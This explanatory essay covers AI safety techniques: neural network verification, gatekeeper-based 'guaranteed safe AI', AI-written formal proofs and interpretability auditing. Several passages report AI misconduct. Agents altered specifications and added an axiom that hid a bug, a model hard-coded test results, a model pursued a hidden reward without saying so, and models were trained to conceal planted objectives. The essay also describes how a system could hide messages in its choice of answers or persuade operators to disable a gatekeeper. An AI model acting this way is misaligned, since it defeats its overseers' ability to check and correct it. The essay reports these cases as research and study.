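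Each split also adds an assumption that can tighten the bounds. Take the case in which the output is x₁ + x₂, where the sum is assumed not to be negative. Over all the inputs, the sum can be as low as −2, when both are −1, but the assumption rules this out. A method called β-CROWN uses the assumption by subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) from the output, where β is zero or positive. Since the amount subtracted cannot be negative in this case, the output is at least (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂), and β = 1 gives the correct lower bound of 0. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that earlier methods solved a linear program for each case, whereas β-CROWN can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines all these steps, won the 2026 competition.

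Katz's team instead used a program that starts by giving every neuron a value, though some of these values may violate the ReLU rule. It repairs the violations one at a time and splits only on neurons that repeated repairs do not settle. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting on all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, the program never needed close to 300 nested splits. Its running time still depended heavily on the size of the input set. At one test point, the program took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs would alter the advice, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

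### The difficulty of verification

Katz and colleagues also showed why no one should expect a method that is fast on every network. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a given set that leads to an output in another given set, such as a set of forbidden outputs. This means that a "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for thousands of others, including many that people have worked on for decades. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

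The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute "or":

> a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This gives 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not a" is computed as 1 − a. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. The network can reach that output exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast and complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

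In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in this proof. A network accepts fractions as inputs, and the part meant to exclude values between 0 and 1 let all of them through. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single layer and one output. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs rather than from depth. Once it is known which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function and a linear program can settle the question quickly.

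Anyone who finds a violation can give a short proof of it by listing which neurons are active. There is no known way to always give a short proof that no violation exists, and most complexity theorists doubt that such a proof always exists. A branch-and-bound proof has to account for every combination of active and inactive neurons, and in the worst case there are 2ⁿ of them for n neurons. So a certificate that a network has no violations could be too large to store, even if the program that checks it is short.

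NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. It may also be harder to verify than it needs to be. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool that reduces the number of stable neurons in a network without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers who want a verifiable network can therefore try to increase the number of stable neurons.

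### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness leaves open how slow the best method must be. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that, for some constant c > 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers used it to show that many other problems need exponential or nearly exponential time.

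AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof. OpenAI released a similar result. Its running time, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√(log n), apart from smaller factors.

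Lower bounds for verification that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the obvious method, which is to divide a network's inputs into regions on which it is linear and check each one. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer can have about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The paper shows that this method is essentially the best possible if the hypothesis is true, and the September 2026 revision keeps that result. Another argument is now needed to show that the method is essentially the best possible. It may still be, since, as Fortnow points out, the failure of an assumption does not make its consequences false.

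The proof that verification is NP-complete does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. Other results by Froese's team also stand, because they rest on a separate assumption that the new algorithms have not refuted. These results suggest that the difficulty grows steeply with the number of inputs, even in shallow networks. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P does not equal NP, as most experts expect, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks.

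The new algorithms also do not make existing verifiers faster. Katz's proof turns formulas into networks, and using a 3-SAT algorithm to verify a network would require the opposite translation. Computational Complexity notes that the OpenAI algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network could easily cause the same problem, since the formula would have to represent every weight and sum in binary. The theoretical saving also grows very slowly with the number of variables. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, log log n/√(log n) is still about 0.97, so there is hardly any saving at that size unless the constant in front is small.

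### Training networks that are easier to verify

Ordinary training scores a network on its output for each example, while certified training also scores it on the worst output that the verifier's bounds allow for any small change to the example. Training therefore pushes the weights toward tight bounds as well as correct answers. Interval bounds, which are very loose on an ordinary network, can be quite useful on a network trained this way.

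Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the test images, α,β-CROWN also proved that the network's answer would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. When training and proof had to cover changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The loss of accuracy is severe, since ordinary training can get well over 90 per cent of these images right.

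A wider network for the 2-step changes was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier could certify only 60.3 per cent of the images. It timed out on about one image in seven, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Even after certified training, a verifier must prove the guarantee separately for each image, so a new photograph has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it.

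Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift the frequency of each answer only slightly, so a clear winner will remain the winner. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, greater than one half, the answer cannot change within a distance of

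> r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and r is a straight-line distance between images treated as lists of numbers. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.64.

The method only needs to run the network, so it works on networks of any size or design. But the guarantee applies to the combined system that takes the vote, not to the network alone. The true value of p is also unknown and has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Users can choose that chance in advance, but a smaller one requires more runs.

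### Properties that people can specify today

The competition's test problems are a good guide to what researchers can currently state precisely enough to prove. Most fall into four groups:

| Property | What the network must do | One of the competition's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Give the same answer after a small change to an input | Recognise an object after a robot's camera moves slightly |
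| Monotonicity | Never give a smaller output for a larger input | Estimate how many records match a database query |
| Output range | Keep its output within limits for a set of inputs | Predict the remaining life of an aircraft component |
| Control stability | Bring a physical system back to a target state | Fly a quadrotor drone |

Global robustness requires local robustness around every input, not just chosen ones. Katz's team expressed it by placing two copies of a network side by side and requiring similar inputs to give similar outputs, but could prove it only for small networks. Athavale and colleagues extended such proofs from about 15 neurons to 500 by directly tracking the difference between the two copies. They also weakened the requirement, so that two similar inputs must receive the same answer only if the network is confident about both. Without an exception of this kind, any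 network that gives two different answers would fail, because some similar inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary between those answers.

Some specifications are about meaning, but only indirectly. One test problem concerns a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is a robot. A language model turns the user's sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether the user is asking this. The verifier proves that the classifier answers correctly for every point in a box around several rewordings of the question. It does not prove that a new rewording will land inside the box, or anything about the chatbot's reply. Another problem concerns a network that draws a car at a requested distance. No one has a formula for how far away a car in a picture looks, so the specification uses a second network to measure it. A proof shows that the two networks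 agree, but both could be wrong.

Control stability comes closest to an objective, because it describes where a system will end up. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like a ball's height above the bottom of a bowl. If the verifier shows that the controller makes this quantity fall at every step throughout a region around the target, the drone will settle at the target from any starting point that keeps it inside that region. The competition models the drone's physics with a small neural network, so the proof applies to a real drone only as far as that model is accurate.

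Even this property would not identify the greenhouse controller's objective. A proof that the thermometer always returns to 20 degrees could hold whether the controller aims to warm the plants or the thermometer. A specification could also refer to values inside the network, but someone would first have to work out which of them represent the goal.

Proofs of this kind are best at ruling out failures that people can describe in advance. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and five possible pieces of advice, engineers can describe many of the failures that matter. No one has a comparable list of failures for a general-purpose language model, and people want to know its objective partly to predict what it will do in situations no one thought to list.

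## The case for proving properties of safeguards and of what AI produces

One approach is to verify the safeguards around an AI model and the things it produces, rather than the model itself. An AI system that runs a power grid acts through the commands it sends, so if a simple, trustworthy checker reviews every command first, nobody has to prove anything about the billions of weights that produced it. Similarly, if an AI system supplies a proof that a program it wrote meets its specification, people can rely on the program without knowing why the system wrote it that way.

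### World model, specification and gatekeeper

Dalrymple and colleagues call their version "guaranteed safe AI". A gatekeeper blocks an AI system's output unless a verifier has confirmed that the consequences the world model predicts meet the safety specification. Developers can build the AI system any way they like, and it need not be interpretable.

Dalrymple's team require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as "the chance of a blackout this year is at most one in a thousand", so that the system gains nothing by exceeding it. With a reward, by contrast, a system can often get more by optimizing harder, which encourages specification gaming.

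Where nobody knows the probabilities, the world model can list what might happen, and the verifier must then show that the action is safe in every case. Dalrymple's team suggest treating human behaviour this way, because an accurate model of people would itself be a very capable AI system. But if the list is long, there may be no useful action that anyone can prove safe.

### One command to a power grid

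Suppose a town gets its electricity from a gas plant and from a power line that overheats above 100 megawatts. Every five minutes an AI system proposes how much the plant should produce, and the line supplies the rest. The specification allows at most a 1 in 100 million chance of overloading the line in each five-minute period, which adds up to about one in a thousand per year. The world model makes these assumptions about the next five minutes:

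- Demand will be between 110 and 130 megawatts, except with a probability of at most 4 in a billion.
- The plant will fail with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.
- If the plant fails, a battery will supply 35 megawatts. The battery fails independently of the plant, with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

The AI system proposes to run the plant at 40 megawatts and attaches a proof:

> If the plant is running, the line carries at most 130 − 40 = 90 megawatts.
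> If the plant has failed and the battery is working, the line carries at most 130 − 35 = 95 megawatts.
> The probability of anything else is at most 4/10⁹ + 1/10⁵ × 1/10⁴ = 5/10⁹.

The chance of an overload is therefore at most 5 in a billion, half of what the specification allows. The gatekeeper checks the steps and passes the command. If the system had proposed 25 megawatts, the line might have had to carry 105 even with everything working, so no valid proof would exist and the gatekeeper would block the command.

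The grid still needs a command, because switching it off is not safe. A simpler backup controller has to be ready to take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the AI system's next command leaves the grid in a state from which the backup can recover. The proof then has to cover about two steps instead of years. A monitor also compares measurements with the world model. If demand reaches 140 megawatts, the model is probably wrong, and the backup takes over.

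### Why an untrusted system may write the proof

It takes some trial and error to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is a correct answer. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Finding one requires searching through a vast number of possible steps, most of which lead nowhere, while the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The checker rejects a false proof regardless of who wrote it or why, so a dishonest system can't get one accepted.

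The system can still influence the outcome by choosing among valid answers. If 1,024 commands would pass, the choice between them can carry ten bits of information, perhaps as a hidden message to another AI system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then choose only whether to give the answer, which conveys a single bit. Few practical problems have just one acceptable answer, though a rule such as "the cheapest safe command" can narrow the choice.

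### Lyapunov functions and neural certificates

The grid proof covers five minutes. Other properties concern where a system ends up in the long run, and nobody can follow every possible course of events that far. With a Lyapunov function, the tool behind the drone stability proof, one only has to check what happens in one step.

Let x be the distance of the grid's frequency from its target, and y the imbalance between supply and demand, both in suitable units. Suppose the controller changes them every second as follows:

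> new x = x/2 + y
> new y = y/2

It is not obvious that the frequency always returns to its target. If x is 0 and y is 1, then x is 1 a second later, so the frequency gets worse at first. But consider

> V = x² + 4y²

V is clearly zero at the target, where x and y are both 0, and positive everywhere else. To show that it also falls at every step, subtract the new V from the old one:

> V − new V = x²/2 + (x/2 − y)² + y²

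Squares are never negative, and this sum is zero only at the target, so V falls at every step. From the starting point above, V falls from 4 to 2, 1.25 and 0.625, and continues towards zero. Anyone can check the algebra by multiplying out the brackets. Finding V is harder. The more obvious choice, x² + y², fails because it rises from 1 to 1.25 in the first second.

When the controller is a neural network, people usually cannot find V by hand, so they train a second network, called a neural certificate, to serve as V. Training penalises this network at states where V breaks one of the conditions. A verifier then looks for remaining violations and feeds any it finds back into training. The training method does not have to be reliable, because only the final check counts. Ammann describes this as leaving the search to AI while the checker stays small and trusted.

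The check takes little computation compared with tracing the system's future states, but it still has to cover every state in the region of interest. If the controller and V are both networks, verification requires bound propagation and case splitting, which become slow as networks grow. However, these networks can be small, even if a huge language model designed them.

Related certificates work for systems that behave partly at random. If V is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from any state, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. A grid that starts where V is 0.001 therefore has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, which is the kind of bound a gatekeeper needs.

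### seL4 and HACMS

The best precedent for a verified safeguard is seL4, a microkernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its code meets its specification. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Large, unverified programs can run on top of seL4 because it prevents a compromised program from interfering with the others. seL4 was one of the verified components in HACMS, the DARPA programme with the manned helicopter.

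This is good evidence that a small verified component can protect a system full of unverified ones. But the proof covered properties that engineers can define exactly, such as access to memory, and nobody proved that the helicopter would not crash. Verification like this also takes more labour than most organisations could fund. According to Ebner's *SafeJIT* (2026), seL4 took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into frameworks and tools. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the CompCert compiler at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

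### AI-written proofs

AI systems have quickly reduced the effort that proofs require. In an early trial described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but still needed a person to act as project manager. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* estimated that its method would save experts 71 per cent of the effort of proving properties of systems software. By that autumn, some researchers had stopped writing proofs themselves.

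In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They proved, among other things, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a list of errors. This holds however work is interleaved across several processor cores, even if the power fails at any moment. The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000.

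Ebner, at Microsoft Research, had agents write a small JavaScript engine and a proof that no input can crash it. Such engines turn programs from any web page into machine code as the programs run, which makes them a favourite target for attackers. The project needed about 182 prompts, 68 of which just praised the agents' work and asked them to continue.

| Project | Who wrote the proof | Effort | Code | Proof |
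|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | About 20 person-years | About 10,000 lines | Over 100,000 lines |
| xv6 | AI agents, with two researchers | 102 days | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| SafeJIT | AI agents, with one researcher | Four weeks | About 6,500 lines | 485,000 lines |

The two MIT researchers spent little more than half a person-year, even if they did nothing else for 102 days. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ. Ebner's theorem does not show that the engine computes the right answers, and the xv6 theorem would hold for a system that never printed anything. But the fall in effort is far too large for these differences to explain.

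F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents also wrote a verified garbage collector, which recycles a program's unused memory, for the OCaml language, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes turning 240 pages of topology into 78,277 lines of machine-checked mathematics in 19 working days.

Proofs have also become easier to maintain. Any change to xv6 alters the compiled program and breaks proofs about it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated theirs 26 times, and a typical update took an agent 35 minutes. People still supplied the main ideas. Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers understood the problem better and restarted it with a more precise goal.

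### What people still have to read

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that AI has changed the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them, because people still have to judge the specification. For the xv6 theorem, a reviewer would need to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor. The reviewer could skip the other 98 per cent, but that still leaves a lot to read carefully.

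Both projects had serious errors in the part that people must read. Ebner found that the model of the computer left out the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of code it is about to run. The engine ignored failed requests to clear that cache, so it could have run outdated code, but the proof still succeeded. The model also assumed that memory addresses were always small enough for the engine's way of storing them. An agent based on a different AI model spotted both assumptions within minutes. Once the model of the computer was corrected, the proofs failed and showed which code to fix.

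One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems, meant to show that files survive a crash, assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about surviving files. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. Early on, agents also changed specifications to make proofs easier. One altered the operating system's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed.

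These gaps can arise without bad intent, but a system that wanted to mislead people would look for them. The system that writes the proof should therefore not make the final decision on the specification or the world model. Ebner's case shows that a second AI system is a useful reviewer, though two models may miss the same errors. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that human experts write world models with the help of narrow AI tools, because full automation would leave the world models open to mistakes or scheming by the AI that writes them.

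Engineers can check whether the battery really supplies 35 megawatts, but regulators and the public should decide the non-technical question of whether a 1 in 100 million risk is low enough. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it an advantage that outsiders can read and challenge a written specification. They suggest having AI systems find situations in which two proposed specifications lead to different verdicts, so that reviewers can argue about specific cases rather than formulas.

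### When the world model is wrong

The grid proof assumes that the plant and the battery fail independently. Suppose instead that only severe cold stops the plant, and that the same cold always stops the battery. The chance of an overload is then about 1 in 100,000 every five minutes, or roughly one a year instead of one in a thousand years. The gatekeeper would still accept the proofs, because they are correct for the model.

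Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this problem is general, because proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not verify the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so flawless software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

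Defenders reply that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. A claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least requires people to write them down. Both points are fair, but the assumptions could still be false.

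Dalrymple's team give a simple way to account for a faulty model. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, an action plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 105,120 five-minute periods, so if ε is one in a million per period, the result for the year is only about 90 per cent. The allowance for a faulty model is then about 10 per cent, a hundred times the one in a thousand chance of an overload that the specification permits. More precise proofs add little unless the world model is about as reliable as they are. A monitor can catch errors that show up gradually, but not a plant and a battery failing at the same moment.

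Dickson adds that a customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system the proof covers. Tamper-resistant hardware could help, but the hardware would also need checking.

### Harms that resist specification

Many of the most feared harms are hard to define. Dickson argues that finding out whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* instead proposes comparing every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and forbidding the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This cautious test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin rather than a virus.

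There is no comparable test for manipulation. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it. The post concedes that chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open a domain, and names electrical grids and supply chains as better candidates. This is a serious limit, because an AI system that persuades an operator to switch off the gatekeeper doesn't need to get a harmful command past it.

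Dickson also expected AI to give major help with formal verification against serious threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. He accepted that AI would help with proving, but thought modelling and specification were the harder part. The proofs of 2026 show how fast the help with proving has come. The work on xv6 and SafeJIT doesn't settle whether he was right about modelling and specification, since processors and programs are among the few things for which people already had nearly exact models.

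In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He argues that anyone who builds only verified tools will lose out to those who build general AI. Defenders of verification reply that many narrow applications could add up to something general. Verified software would also strengthen containment, because a gatekeeper is itself a program that an AI system may attack. But Ebner's theorem doesn't cover attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, and a capable system could look for weaknesses of that kind.

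### The objective behind the gatekeeper

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the approach aims to contain an AI system while still getting useful work out of it, not to guide or alter its goals. A gatekeeper for the greenhouse could predict the plants' temperature from the burner, the lamp and the weather, and block any setting that would take them outside 18 to 22 degrees. The plants would then survive no matter which of the three objectives the controller had. A controller whose objective was to burn fuel would still choose 22 degrees whenever it could, and the grower might never find out that this was why the bills were high.

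The AI system's objective matters less under this arrangement because it can only affect what the specification leaves open. That may be very little for a grid or a microkernel, but it is nearly everything for an assistant that talks to people, or one that helps write the specifications. The gatekeeper's proofs don't show what such a system is trying to do.

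## The case for reading objectives from a network's internals

The three possible greenhouse controllers have the same winter record, but they will behave differently in March. A controller's behavior depends only on its inputs and weights, so the difference between them must already exist in their weights in winter, before it appears in their behavior. The basic case for interpretability is that if a system has an objective, that objective must be somewhere in the computation.

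Researchers also have far better access to a network than to a brain. They can record every number it computes, rerun it on exactly the same input, and change one number to see the effect. A system that wanted to deceive its developers could easily learn to say the right things, because training rewards that directly, but disguising the computation behind its words would presumably be harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI. The obstacle is that nothing in the network shows what each number represents.

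### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of thousands of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The list at a given layer is called an activation, written h. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the concept is present, the further h lies in that direction.

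A linear probe looks for one such direction. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, say honest and dishonest answers, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

> score = w · h + b

is positive for dishonest answers and negative for honest ones. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding up the results. This is so cheap that a developer can run a probe on everything a model writes.

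Suppose the grower wants a probe for the plants' temperature. All winter, the plants' temperature and the thermometer reading rose and fell together, so a probe trained on that record could track either. The grower would need examples in which the two differ, such as hours when the lamp was on. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the network contains the information, and the network may not use it to control the burner.

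### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to break activations down into all the concepts they contain, without any labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites h as a longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds h from them:

> f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
> ĥ = W₂f + b₂
> loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Training minimizes the loss. The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

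Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: the plants' temperature with direction (1, 0), the thermometer with (0, 1) and the fuel level with (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 of the plants' feature plus 0.8 of the thermometer's, or as 1 of the fuel feature. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 1.4λ for the mixture and λ for fuel, so training favours fuel. This penalty lets an autoencoder find more concepts than an activation has numbers, provided that few are active at once. The autoencoder can also be wrong, because the network may have been tracking the plants and the thermometer. Someone still has to label the features, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate each one most.

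A transcoder uses almost the same formula, but it takes the input to one part of the network and predicts that part's output, rather than rebuilding its own input. Its features therefore describe a step in the computation.

### Circuit tracing and steering

Circuit tracing follows these steps through the network for one particular text. Researchers replace parts of the network with transcoders and hold fixed which earlier tokens the model draws on. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is then

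> fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the activation and eⱼ is the direction to which feature j responds. If fᵢ is 3 and the product of the directions is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j. A diagram of the largest contributions is called an attribution graph.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to explain an odd reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the tool's result. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out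 the answer before it saw the tool's output and then kept to it.

The graph describes a simplified stand-in for the network, so its explanation needs a test on the network itself. Steering provides one. Researchers add a concept's direction v to the activation while the model is running,

> h → h + αv

and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If adding the fuel direction raises the burner setting and adding the plants' direction does nothing, the grower has learned something about what drives the burner.

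Fraser-Taliente's team tried this on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, Opus 4.6 already represented "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. When the team changed the activation there from "rabbit" to "mouse", about half the time the poem no longer ended in "rabbit". In another test, a user asked for an odd number, while hidden instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed the representation of "reward" to "penalty" at a single token, odd answers became much more common. This is a toy case, but it shows the kind of link an auditor of objectives wants to find between a representation of what earns reward and the model's choice.

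### Translating activations into English

Activation oracles are copies of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about the model's activations. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, for example about a system prompt that the oracle cannot see (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*). Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that the oracles matched or beat earlier methods on auditing tests. However, the question can suggest the answer, and Fraser-Taliente's team saw scores change by about 10 per cent when they reworded the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents oracles that fail to detect particular concepts.

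A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no question. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to reproduce the activation. Both first practise on summaries written by another model, and then reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

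> FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The practice stage reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares lists of numbers and does not measure whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente's team found many false claims. For a text on Korean history, an NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, the team translated the descriptions into French. This barely lowered the score, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the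 words.

There is better evidence that NLAs can reveal what a model cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. But on some tests the NLAs got worse after the first 100 rounds of training, even as their reconstructions kept improving, perhaps because details that help an auditor do little for reconstruction.

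### The auditing game of 2025

To test whether these methods can find an objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Anthropic made one for an auditing game in 2025. As Fraser-Taliente's team describe it, the model was first trained on data that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

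Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) attributes their success to inspecting sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques available to them. The result was encouraging because the model had learned to keep its objective secret.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic had AI agents repeat the game in July 2025. A single agent succeeded only 13 per cent of the time and tended to get stuck on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability and a tool for searching the training data were critical to success.

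Those two tools may have served much the same purpose. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way to search for the planted documents. An objective that arises by accident will probably have no document describing it.

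Fraser-Taliente's team therefore replayed the game with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder trained only on general text. Agents with the NLA could find the objective without access to the training data, whereas the autoencoder did not reliably help. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that connected this to known biases of reward models. The NLA helped agents see what the quirks had in common, which is closer to finding an objective, though it didn't help them find many more individual quirks.

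### A benchmark of 56 models

One planted objective is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

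The most effective tools did not use the models' internals. In text completion, the agent has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply. These tools worked well only when another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for them.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
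|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from another model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from another model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from another model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. One such model was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but also in 15 with text completion. When models had stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with interpretability tools than with chat alone.

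The agent struggled partly because it used the tools badly. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated these false admissions. A stronger investigator might do better with the same evidence.

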